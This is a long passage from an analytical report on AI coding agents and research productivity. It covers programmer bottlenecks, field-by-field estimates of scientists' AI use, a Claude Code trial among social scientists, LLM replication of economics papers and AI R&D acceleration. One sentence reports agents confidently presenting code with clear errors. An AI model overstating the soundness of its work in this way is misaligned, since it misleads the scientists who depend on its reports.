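The gain shrinks as the work gets further from typing. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, meaning steps done by people that limit the output of the whole process. They use this pattern to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and the human work that follows it. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work, and a large one would mean that either could easily replace the other. Some of the gap may only be delay, since code written today may reach users months later. The study also covers mostly public projects and leaves out software that companies build for internal use.

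Review is the best-documented bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* and found that after agents arrived, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data on 720,542 engineers up to August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

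At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company handled the increase mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

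Agents may not have caused the thinner reviews. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects and found that reviews became quicker, less detailed and more lenient, but that the same happened in projects with no agent activity. Some developers in those projects may have used AI without leaving traces. Awan also found that developers who worked with agents did slightly more testing and wrote 77% longer pull request descriptions.

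It is still unclear whether agents' code needs more fixing later than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests in popular projects had no more security warning signs than people's and needed no more follow-up work per line. Compared with human changes, the odds that someone later undid a change were half as high for the best of the five agents and 31% higher for the worst. But *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), which tracks whole projects month by month, reports that automated warnings rose by 18% and code complexity by 35% after projects adopted agents as their first AI tool. More complex code is harder to understand and so takes longer to change, but the slowdown might not show up for years.

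Programmers used some of the time they saved to do more work. One Microsoft engineer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues about splitting a huge test project into five files, a job the engineer would never have attempted before. Another would give an agent a task, then review other people's code or sit in a meeting while it worked. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that employees at one American technology company took on more tasks and worked longer hours after they adopted AI, and that some were prompting it over lunch.

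It is less certain whether people now spend more time deciding what to build. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes one study in which access to Copilot moved developers' time from project management to coding, and another in which developers spent more effort on coordination. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the main app stores since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. A growing share of new apps never found even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps weren't worth building, or users are slow to discover good ones.

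### Better tools or better organisation

This evidence may mean that large gains will come only after teams reorganise. He and colleagues point to the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only where firms also changed their workflows, trained people and let them make more decisions. Their own company fits this pattern fairly well, since it took ten months to reach its target and gained much more in code projects started since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%). *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) argues, from a sample of engineering blogs and Reddit threads, that a team's expertise and the way it organises review determine whether agents help or harm. However, this theory is built from opinions, and none of the studies here randomly assigned teams to reorganise. Much of the gain at He's company also came from individuals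 using the tools more, and the order to double output had almost no effect of its own.

The disappointing studies may instead be out of date. The developers in METR's first trial, who were 19% slower with AI, used models from early 2025, and the ten who came back later in the year seemed to be faster with AI. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 40% with autocomplete alone, by 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside the programmer, and by 180% with agents that work alone. The 19% slowdown almost certainly doesn't apply to today's tools.

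Better tools have also increased the output of finished software, but by much less. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30%. Unless teams change how they work, this gap would close only if the tools took over review as well, which had happened only in part at He's company by April 2026. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat there, and the share they merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. But when reviewers approve most changes without comment, a steady merge rate is poor evidence that the code is good.

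## How widely scientists use AI, field by field

Research leaves no record like programmers' commits, so scientists' use of AI has to be estimated from surveys, AI companies' usage logs and traces in published papers. The estimates range from 4% to 81%, mostly because teams counted different things as use and asked different groups of people. But fields do differ, and those that already depend on computers tend to show higher use with every method.

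### How many scientists use AI

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed about 600 scientists for their September 2026 report, and nearly half used some form of AI every day. About the same share of programmers did in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, so scientists might be a year behind. However, the scientists' figure includes specialised scientific models, which they used about as much as coding assistants, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

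A survey of 600 people is also too small to give reliable rates for single disciplines. If it covered 20 disciplines equally, each would have 30 respondents, and a rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. People who like AI are probably also more willing to answer questions about it. Most of the report's authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell Gemini and develop specialised models such as AlphaFold, so they have an interest in showing that scientists use AI a lot.

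AI companies can count their users, but they usually don't know which of them are scientists. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) used a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from 2025 and counted a message as "advanced" if it was about research in mathematics or the hard sciences and needed at least graduate-level knowledge to answer well. The number of these messages grew by 47% over the year, to 8.4 million a week, and by January 2026 about 1.3 million people were sending them each week.

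OpenAI cites a UNESCO figure that about 0.1% of the world's population, or roughly 8 million people, are scientists. If all 1.3 million people who asked ChatGPT research-level questions in a given week were scientists, they would make up about 16% of that total. Many were students or engineers, so the true share is lower. But 16% underestimates how many scientists use AI in general, because it leaves out those who only ask for help with grammar and those who prefer another company's model. Use was fairly light, at six or seven advanced messages per person per week.

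Codreanu and colleagues filtered Google's logs more strictly. They used one classifier to remove interactions that were unrelated to work or were for education. They then kept only the occupations in which most research takes place, and used another classifier to separate the science people in those occupations do from their other work. Scientific occupations accounted for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment, so scientists probably use it more than most workers do. The occupation filter may have excluded some people who do research, such as doctors who do it on the side.

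Liao and colleagues avoided the problem of identifying scientists by studying people who had applied to OpenAI as academic researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI offered free ChatGPT access to 100,000 researchers. By 10 August it had more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, and it decided to fill the first 10,000 places by lottery, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). The lottery makes the winners similar to the other applicants, but everyone who applied wanted ChatGPT. The 1,819 scientists in the study are therefore good evidence of what keen users do, but not of how many scientists use AI.

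OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publish the results. On 16 November, the day it presented them on its website, it announced in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it would extend free access to up to 200,000 researchers. Shan and Chatterji work at OpenAI, and Liao, who is at Berkeley, is a paid contractor for OpenAI.

### Traces of AI in published papers

Journals could in principle count AI use without relying on AI companies, because most let authors use AI as long as they declare it. But few authors declare it, according to Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen. He made the comment to *Nature*, and a Chinese science newspaper reported it (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). Researchers therefore look for changes in the words that scientists use.

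Weixin Liang and colleagues did this in 2025 for about 1.1 million papers and preprints, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. They did not try to decide whether any particular author had used AI, which is very unreliable. They estimated the share for a whole group of papers at once, with a mixture model:

$$P(x)=(1-\alpha)\,P_H(x)+\alpha\,P_A(x)$$

Using texts whose origin it knew, the team estimated how likely a sentence is to have a certain mix of words if a person wrote it, and how likely if a language model wrote or reworked it. It then found the share of AI-modified sentences that best matched the words in each month's papers. By September 2024, the estimated share was up to 22% in computer science, compared with at most 9% in mathematics and in the *Nature* family of journals.

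Dmitry Kobak and colleagues used a simpler method on more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They measured how much more often certain words, such as "delves", appeared in 2024 than the trend from earlier years predicted. They concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers. The 13.5% is a minimum because authors who use AI may avoid or delete the telltale words.

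Both studies measure only help with prose, so they miss a scientist who wrote every sentence unaided but had an agent run the entire analysis. They also end in 2024, before coding agents were common, and Codreanu and colleagues note that papers always appear some time after the work. People may also have begun to pick up AI vocabulary from what they read, which would raise later estimates.

Papers can also show which AI models scientists used in the research itself. Ana Trišović, who co-wrote Google's report, worked on an earlier study that looked at this. It found that use of foundation models, large general models that others adapt to their own tasks, grew fastest in linguistics, computer science and engineering. Vision models, which interpret images, were the most common, though the share of language models was growing. The study's figures would include a biologist who trains a vision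 model to count cells, but usually not one who asks ChatGPT for ideas.

### Why 4% and 81% can both be right

The table puts these figures side by side.

| Rate | Who or what | Tool | What counts as use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Education researchers, early 2026 | Coding agents | More than once a week | Anthropic |
| At least 13.5% | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Language models | Abstract has excess AI vocabulary | Kobak and colleagues |
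| About 16% | World's scientists, January 2026 | ChatGPT | Research-level messages in a given week, if all senders are scientists | Calculated from OpenAI |
| 20% | Quantitative social scientists, early 2026 | Coding agents | More than once a week | Anthropic |
| Up to 22% | Sentences in computer science papers, September 2024 | Language models | AI wrote or modified the sentence | Liang and colleagues |
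| Nearly 50% | Scientists in Google's survey, 2026 | Any AI, including specialised models | Every day | Codreanu and colleagues |
| 68% | Academic scientists with free accounts, 2026 | ChatGPT | At least three messages about research ideas | Liao and colleagues |
| 81% | Quantitative social scientists, early 2026 | Generative AI | Ever, for research | Anthropic |

An economist who once used a chatbot to tidy an abstract would count towards the 81% but probably not towards any other figure in the table. The 81% and the 20% differ only because the same people were asked different questions. The 4% is for the same question as the 20%, but only among education researchers, and so few of them answered that it may represent just a few people. Economists were the most likely to use agents in that survey, at 39%.

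Some of the figures would change a lot if their definitions changed slightly. The 68% would have been higher if Liao and colleagues had counted anyone who sent a single message about research ideas. If Google's team had asked about weekly use, its figure would almost certainly have been well above half.

### How Anthropic sorted 207,049 research sessions

The best data for comparing many fields come from Anthropic, since none of the sources above is detailed enough. Its researchers wanted to know what scientists do with Claude without reading their unpublished work. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026, in Korean) describes the method. A language model read each transcript and attached labels from a fixed list, such as "chemistry" or "data cleaning". The researchers kept only the labels and reported a category only if enough different accounts fell into it.

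The model first classified each session as scientific research or not, then assigned each research session to one field, one subfield and one task from SciNet, a catalogue of the work researchers do. Lukas Althoff, one of the report's lead authors, built SciNet with Cristian Alamos. They modelled it on O\*NET, in which the US Labor Department describes the tasks of each occupation.

Althoff explains in *SciNet* that language models also wrote the task descriptions. They started from the fields in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly papers, and worked down to smaller and smaller specialities. The team then checked the result against thousands of papers and a collection of wet-lab protocols. The version in Anthropic's report has 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks. An earlier release from March 2026 had 30 fields and 302 subfields, so anyone who compares this report with a later one should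 check that the categories haven't changed.

Anthropic generated 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels to test the classifier. The classifier chose the right field for 83% of them, the right subfield for 74% and the right task for 69%. About half of the transcripts contained the wording of their own label, which made them easier to classify. On the rest, it got the task right 64% of the time. This is far better than random guessing among 7,262 tasks, but roughly a third of the task labels are still wrong. Real conversations are probably messier than artificial ones, so the true error rate may be higher.

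If these errors are random, they would move sessions from large categories into small ones and make the fields look more alike than they are. Consistent errors could instead exaggerate the differences. For example, if the classifier often labeled biologists' debugging sessions as computer science, it would overstate how much computer scientists use Claude. Anthropic tried to prevent this by classifying sessions by research topic instead of tool. It also repeated the analysis using only the roughly 60% of sessions that the classifier rated 4 or 5 for confidence, and the correlations in the report changed by no more than 0.04. This is only mildly reassuring, because a language model can repeatedly make the same mistake with high confidence.

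### Which fields use Claude most

The sample covers 2 August to 30 September 2026. About 129,000 sessions come from Claude's chat and Cowork, an agent for general office work, and about 78,000 come from Claude Code. In chat and Cowork, the largest fields were computer science with 11.9% of sessions, engineering with 8.4% and medicine with 7.7%. Much of the variation between fields reflects the number of people in each. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between a field's share of the world's researchers and its share of sessions was 0.79.

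Computer science, mathematics, statistics and the social sciences had more sessions than expected from their number of researchers, while chemistry and medicine had fewer. Medicine had the third-most sessions but was still under-represented, because so many of the world's researchers work in it.

The differences between fields are much larger in Claude Code. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of Claude Code sessions, 7.6 times their share of researchers. One subfield, artificial intelligence and machine learning, has 1.2% of researchers and accounted for 15.2% of sessions. Researchers in the humanities and in social sciences other than economics used Claude Code little.

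The divide also exists within fields. Computational biologists and computational neuroscientists were among the heavy users, although biology as a whole depends on the wet lab. Robotics researchers also ranked high, even though they work with physical machines. "Biologists" may therefore be too broad a group for predicting who will use these tools, since one might spend all day with sequence data and another with mice.

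A ratio like 7.6 is not an adoption rate. Suppose that *s* is a field's share of sessions and *n* its share of researchers. The ratio then depends both on how many people in the field use the tool and on how often they use it:

$$\frac{s}{n}=\frac{a_f}{a}\times\frac{u_f}{u}$$

Here *a_f* is the adoption rate in the field, *a* is the adoption rate among all researchers, and *u_f* and *u* are the average numbers of sessions per user in the field and overall. Computer scientists might be 7.6 times as likely as researchers overall to use Claude Code, or equally likely but with 7.6 times as many sessions each. Higher adoption alone can explain the difference only if fewer than about 13% of all researchers use Claude Code, since no adoption rate can exceed 100%. If more do, part of the difference must come from more sessions per user.

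The data probably understate AI use in some laboratory fields, for two reasons. The sample includes only personal plans, so it leaves out chemists whose employers pay for Claude through a company account. Anthropic also compared the sessions with all of the world's researchers, including those in China, where it blocks access and where a large share of the world's chemists work. Chemistry would therefore fall short of its expected share even if chemists elsewhere used Claude as much as other researchers. I don't expect either problem to explain the whole gap, since both also affect computer science.

 

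### What scientists use it for

SciNet also contains estimates of how much time researchers spend on each task. Anthropic's researchers grouped the tasks into eight kinds of work and compared each kind's share of research time with its share of sessions. The table shows the three kinds with the clearest contrast.

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude chat and Cowork sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
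|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

"Research time" leaves out teaching, reviewing and other duties, which take up 63.4% of researchers' time by SciNet's estimate, so data gathering is about a tenth of their total working time. Sessions and time also aren't directly comparable, because a session might be a two-minute question or an agent working through an afternoon. Researchers could have handed a lot of one kind of work over to AI even if it accounts for few sessions.

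With that caution, the low figure for data gathering makes sense. It was lowest for physical collection, such as clinical and biochemical data, while online data collection could get a larger share of sessions than of scientists' time. Anthropic's researchers link the pattern to what AI can do, since Claude saw little use on the tasks they judged hardest for a model, most of which were physical. Scientists' priorities can't explain it, because the 528 researchers surveyed for the same report ranked data gathering and generating ideas as the most important parts of research, and Claude saw relatively little use for either.

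Drafting manuscripts was the most common task in both parts of the sample, at 18.6% of chat and Cowork sessions and 11.1% of Claude Code sessions. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's survey of social scientists, in which only a third of AI users had ever used AI to draft prose. The two groups are different, and social scientists may be unusually reluctant to use AI for drafting. The classifier may also have labeled some editing as drafting, because it had to choose one task for each session and its task labels are its least reliable.

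The OpenAI figures differ again. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. Liao and colleagues calculated the shares for each person and then averaged them, so every scientist counted equally, whereas Anthropic counted every session equally. If nine scientists each sent ten messages, all about reading, and a tenth sent 1,000, all about code, reading would average 90% per scientist but make up only 8% of all messages. This choice of method alone could explain some of the difference between the companies' results.

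The two reports also measure the use of AI for research ideas differently. Claude users spent few of their sessions on generating ideas, while 68% of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT for it. A scientist needed to send only three such messages to be included in that 68%, so the same person could fit both findings. Scientists mostly chose the research question themselves. They asked ChatGPT to propose one in about 23% of the messages about ideas. In 36% they wanted it to improve an idea they already had, and in 35% they brought a specific problem for it to work on.

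Liao and colleagues also found that more than a quarter of the scientists had used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, told *Nature* that this was worrying. A survey might well have found a smaller share, because people tend not to admit to things that journals forbid. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, relied on automatic labels, and its researchers did not read the messages, so nobody could check by hand what the scientists were evaluating.

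### How much time scientists think they save

Scientists in Google's survey reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. OpenAI asked 251 of its participants how long their work would take without AI at the same quality, and they estimated about 1.9 times as long. The estimate was highest for writing research software, at 2.83 times, and lowest for research administration, at 1.35 times.

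These two results are compatible if scientists use AI for only part of the week. If a task takes *t* hours with AI and 1.9*t* hours without it, using AI saves 0.9*t* hours, so a saving of seven hours corresponds to just under eight hours of AI-assisted work. If a week's work takes 40 hours instead of 47, the overall speed-up is about 1.2, much less than 1.9.

Both figures may be too high. According to 许, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. The programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed, and there is no obvious reason why scientists would do better. Scientists may underestimate the time they spend checking answers. About a third of requests led to a follow-up in which the scientist asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer, and 45.4% of respondents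 named the time spent checking and correcting as a difficulty, making it the most common one.

Expectations differ by field in much the same way as use does. OpenAI asked its participants to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. In mathematics and statistics, 31% expected AI to cut this to three years or less, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. Only 250 people answered, so each percentage may be based on a handful of scientists.

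## Coding agents in research done on a computer

The comparison with programming ought to hold best for research done almost entirely on a computer. Quantitative social scientists usually start from a dataset, such as a census or a survey, and write code that cleans it, analyses it and produces the tables for a paper. In *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, Rainey (2026) looked through several archives of published code in political science and found that a typical project has one to six scripts and 500 to 2,500 lines. A coding agent can easily read a project of that size at once.

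Agents are also fairly good at the work. *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) reports that agents scored 77% to 81% on the test the authors' World Bank team uses to hire research assistants. It also cites a benchmark of econometric tasks in which agents got 79% of results right at the first attempt and 97% when they could run their code and revise it. Programmers benefit from the same quick feedback. However, the agents in the World Bank tests wrote complex code, and the reasons for some of their analytical decisions were unclear.

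### Who uses coding agents in the social sciences

In an Anthropic survey by Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers, 81% of social scientists had tried AI for research, but only 20% regularly used a coding agent. Regular use ranged from 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists to 6% in public health and communications and 4% in education.

Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents weekly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. The reason may be that doctoral students write most of the code in academia. A professor who already hands the coding to a student has less to gain from an agent. Youth alone is a poor explanation, because at Microsoft the most junior engineers were slightly less likely than mid-career ones to try a new agent.

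Researchers with typically male names used agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names. The gap persisted within the same discipline and career stage. It was slightly larger among people who had already tried AI for research, so a reluctance among women to try AI can't be the only cause. Researchers at the top 25 universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents. If agents raise output, these differences could widen existing inequalities, at least for a while.

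The most common use of AI was writing code for data analysis, which 97% of agent users and 77% of other AI users had asked it to do. Most of the other users were therefore already getting code from a chatbot, then running and fixing it themselves.

Agent users also reported starting about 10% more empirical projects and posting about 75% more working papers (papers made public before peer review) over the previous six months than colleagues in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They did not report submitting more papers to journals. The team had planned the survey as the first stage of an experiment that could test whether agents caused the difference.

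### A randomised trial of Claude Code

Lyttelton and Wilmers recruited researchers, from third-year doctoral students to full professors, who worked with quantitative data and had an empirical paper from the last six months. In all, 1,208 people at universities in the United States and Canada qualified. The team separately followed the 248 who already used coding agents. It randomly chose 400 of the other 960 to receive a tutorial and two months of Claude Max, a subscription that includes Claude Code. The remaining 560 were the control group.

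The fullest account of the method outside the working paper is a Korean news report, *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026). The team randomised whole departments, presumably because colleagues in the same department would have shared tips and blurred the comparison. It registered its outcome measures in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. It surveyed everyone again after three and six months, and about four-fifths of each group answered the last survey.

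The table compares the 400, and separately the 248 early adopters, with the control group. The figures are adjusted for differences the team measured at the start.

| Outcome after six months | Given Claude Code | Early adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | +14% | +24% |
| Papers posted or submitted | +3.5% | +27% |
| Quality of a recent paper | +0.02 standard deviations | +0.28 standard deviations |
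| Estimated effort behind the paper | +0.05 standard deviations | +0.24 standard deviations |

*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, graded the papers on six dimensions of quality and estimated how much effort each would have taken a competent team with the tools of 2023 or earlier. A difference of 0.02 standard deviations would move an average paper from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and a difference of 0.28 would move it to the 61st. Among the 400 scientists, only the increase in projects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

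The count of papers includes working papers, journal submissions and resubmissions. Its 95% interval runs from −6.4% to +14.5%, so papers may have increased as much as projects did, or fallen slightly. A project started in April is rarely ready for a journal by September, so the extra projects could become extra papers in 2027, or the researchers could abandon them. Participants counted their own projects and papers, and some of those with free access may have been quicker to call a half-formed idea a project.

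The trial increased participants' use of agents only moderately. Their free access ended after two months, and by the sixth month 46% of them used agents regularly, compared with 27% of the control group, who had started without the team's help. If the offer affected only the 19% of participants it turned into regular users, a 3.5% average rise in papers would mean a rise of about 18% for those people, with an interval from about −34% to +76%. The same calculation gives 74% more projects, three times the lead of the early adopters, so the assumption is too strong and other participants must have benefited as well. Still, the trial doesn't rule out a large gain in papers for people who use agents every week.

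### Faster coding, same obstacles

The 400 used their new tool mainly for the technical work in the middle of a project. In their most recent papers, 34% had used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The figures were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives different assumptions. The two groups used AI about equally for ideas and research design.

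However, only 34% of researchers without agents called cleaning data and coding a moderate or major constraint, compared with 56% for access to data and 49% for writing. Of the 400, 55% said coding had become faster or easier, but only 6% said they had more time to think or write.

Consistent with this explanation, participants who had spent more time on coding than on writing before the trial produced 23.6% more papers. But the team had not registered this comparison in advance, and anyone who checks enough subgroups will find a gain by chance. The team also suggests, without having tested it, that the interface played a role. Claude Code ran in a terminal, where it feels natural to ask for a regression but not for a new dataset or a draft of the discussion section. If so, part of the problem comes from the product's design and may no longer apply.

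### Why early adopters looked so much better

The early adopters had a 27% lead in papers, almost eight times the estimate for people who got the tool by chance. The most likely reason for the difference is selection. A doctoral student at a top university who is about to look for a job has strong reasons both to try a new agent and to post papers quickly. The team adjusted for the characteristics it could measure, which did not include ambition.

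Selection may not explain all of the early adopters' lead. They had used agents for longer and used AI in more parts of their work, including the stages before analysis. All of them used agents, while fewer than half of the 400 were using them regularly by the end. A fair guess is that agents account for some of the early adopters' lead in new projects, where the trial found a clear effect, and for much less of their lead in papers and quality.

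Researchers kept adopting agents regardless. Among those who got no free access, including the early adopters, regular use rose from 20% in March to 40% in early October. Of the 400 who had free access, 31% paid for Claude Max after it ended, compared with 14% of the control group. Some probably used grant money, but about $100 a month is a real cost for a doctoral student. Programmers in METR's second trial were also unwilling to give up a tool whose benefit was hard to measure.

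Anthropic's involvement in the research is a reason for some caution. Massenkoff works there, and Wilmers took a paid position there during the study while on leave from MIT. According to 송, the working paper names MIT's business school as the funder and describes Anthropic's contribution as free accounts and the computing used for the analysis. But Lyttelton and Wilmers wrote in their recruitment notice that the Gates Foundation and Anthropic were providing the funding. An Anthropic model also graded papers that some authors had produced with an Anthropic product, and it could have given higher grades to work that resembled its own. However, the main result was disappointing, and a company would be unlikely to advertise it. That result and the study's method make this the best available evidence on coding agents in any science, though it may not apply to fields with other obstacles.

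### Rerunning 4,452 economics papers

A researcher who reanalyses published work with its original data and code avoids one of those obstacles, access to data. Leading economics journals have long required authors to publish a replication package, the files others need to reproduce the results. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) collected all the packages they could find from five top journals and built a workflow that uses a language model to work through them. Their study covers 4,452 articles, compared with dozens or hundreds in earlier large studies of reproducibility. A single economist spending one week on each package would need almost 90 years to get through them all.

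The model first runs the original code and compares the output with the published numbers. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78% of the total. These articles are not necessarily wrong, because a rounding difference, missing data or a mistake by the model could each produce a mismatch, and the computations for the appendices are less complete than those for the articles.

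The workflow then tests how fragile the results are by removing small amounts of data. In 963 of the 1,908 articles tested, removing a single unit, such as one person, firm or country, changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an estimate close to zero can easily double, and an article with hundreds of estimates is more likely to contain a fragile one. Until recently, economists had tried this check on only nine published articles.

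Next the model looks for better ways to do the same calculation. In 496 articles it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. Some of these gains came from standard programming practice and some from mathematics that the original researchers hadn't used. Most economists have no training as software engineers, so a model that can apply both economics and software engineering has an advantage.

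In 923 articles the model also developed an extension of the original analysis that fitted the article's goals and assumptions, but it is uncertain how many of these extensions matter. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026), a Harvard physicist who worked on this project as a contractor for Anthropic, describes running into this problem with another toolkit. Claude connected a set of exact calculations to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

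Running the original code also repeats any error in it. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, therefore gave agents the original data and a description of the methods, but not the code, the results or the paper itself. The agents wrote their own analysis, and a program compared their tables with the published ones cell by cell. This is a stricter test because it also shows whether a paper describes its methods well enough for others to follow.

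### Mending the software that scientists share

Biologists and other scientists depend on shared programs that small academic teams wrote to accompany a paper and then had little time to maintain. In July 2026, OpenAI published eight case studies of scientists who used agents to repair or rebuild such programs. Five of the projects used only Codex, and three combined it with Claude Code. In one case study, GPT-5.5 replaced the outdated system for building and installing cyvcf2, a library that reads files of genetic variants.

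Scientists reported in the case studies that agents produced a first version quickly, but dealing with unusual cases and small numerical differences took much longer. Agents often sounded confident about work that contained clear errors. The best safeguard was a target the scientists had set beforehand, such as exact agreement with an older program or simulated data with a known answer. The scientists wrote less code and spent more of their time deciding what counted as correct.

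Easy rewriting could also scatter users across several versions that nobody maintains, if anyone can produce a new version of a popular program in a week. The teams behind cyvcf2 and MHCflurry, another of the eight programs, avoided this by getting their changes into the original projects. A third program, rustar-aligner, is a rewrite of one that had no active maintainers, so a new community took over the rewritten version. All eight teams had agreed to describe their work for a company that sells one of the tools, so failed projects are probably missing from this group.

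### AI research, where computers are the laboratory

AI researchers are even closer to programmers, because the things they study are programs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often agents complete the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

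These rates cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder jobs as agents improve, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid the jobs that agents do badly. In an earlier instalment, which OpenAI published in September under the same title, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

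Like chemists, AI researchers have to run experiments. An agent might write a new training method in an hour, but the researcher has to train a model with it to learn whether it works, which can occupy expensive chips for days or weeks. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents don't account for the whole increase.

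That month, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59%. Increased allocation to other models made up about 85% of the drop. Chips are scarce enough that researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for them.

Computing time is still an easier constraint than a wet lab. A training run can continue overnight with nobody handling samples, and an agent can read the numbers it produces directly. A company with enough money can also buy more chips and run many experiments at once.

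The best outside evidence on how much AI research has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examined internal data on models, staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

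The estimate of a doubling is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The team saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether computing power will become one.

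### Why a doubling needs much faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains what a doubling would require of the researchers. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the starting point is that a model's ability depends on the computing power that goes into its training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra settles on two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both people's work and computing time for experiments, which Cotra combines in a simple formula:

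$$R=L^{1/2}E^{1/2}$$

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. AI would therefore have to make researchers four to nine times as productive. Cotra thinks the figure today may be nearer ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, but such self-reports have misled before, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

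Kwa (2026), also at METR, based an estimate on the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. On standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but notes that others at METR disagree. The calculation treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from before 2025. This is doubtful, because lines of code rose far more than releases among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied.

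Cotra's formula assumes that extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and the human work that follows it. If the elasticity between labour and computing power were equally low, and both had equal weight, even unlimited labour would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 26%. METR's estimate would then be far too high to come from faster researchers alone. Either AI researchers can save a lot of computing time, for example by catching a bug before a long run or testing an idea on a small model first, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR believes. The unredacted evidence might show which is true.

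The difference between these gains and the small effects in social science may also be due to how much AI people use. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and by October $2,400. The social scientists in the trial got a subscription worth about $100 a month. A subscription buys more use than the same money at public prices, but OpenAI's researchers probably still used far more. Few university departments could afford that much use.

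## Which research tasks resemble programming

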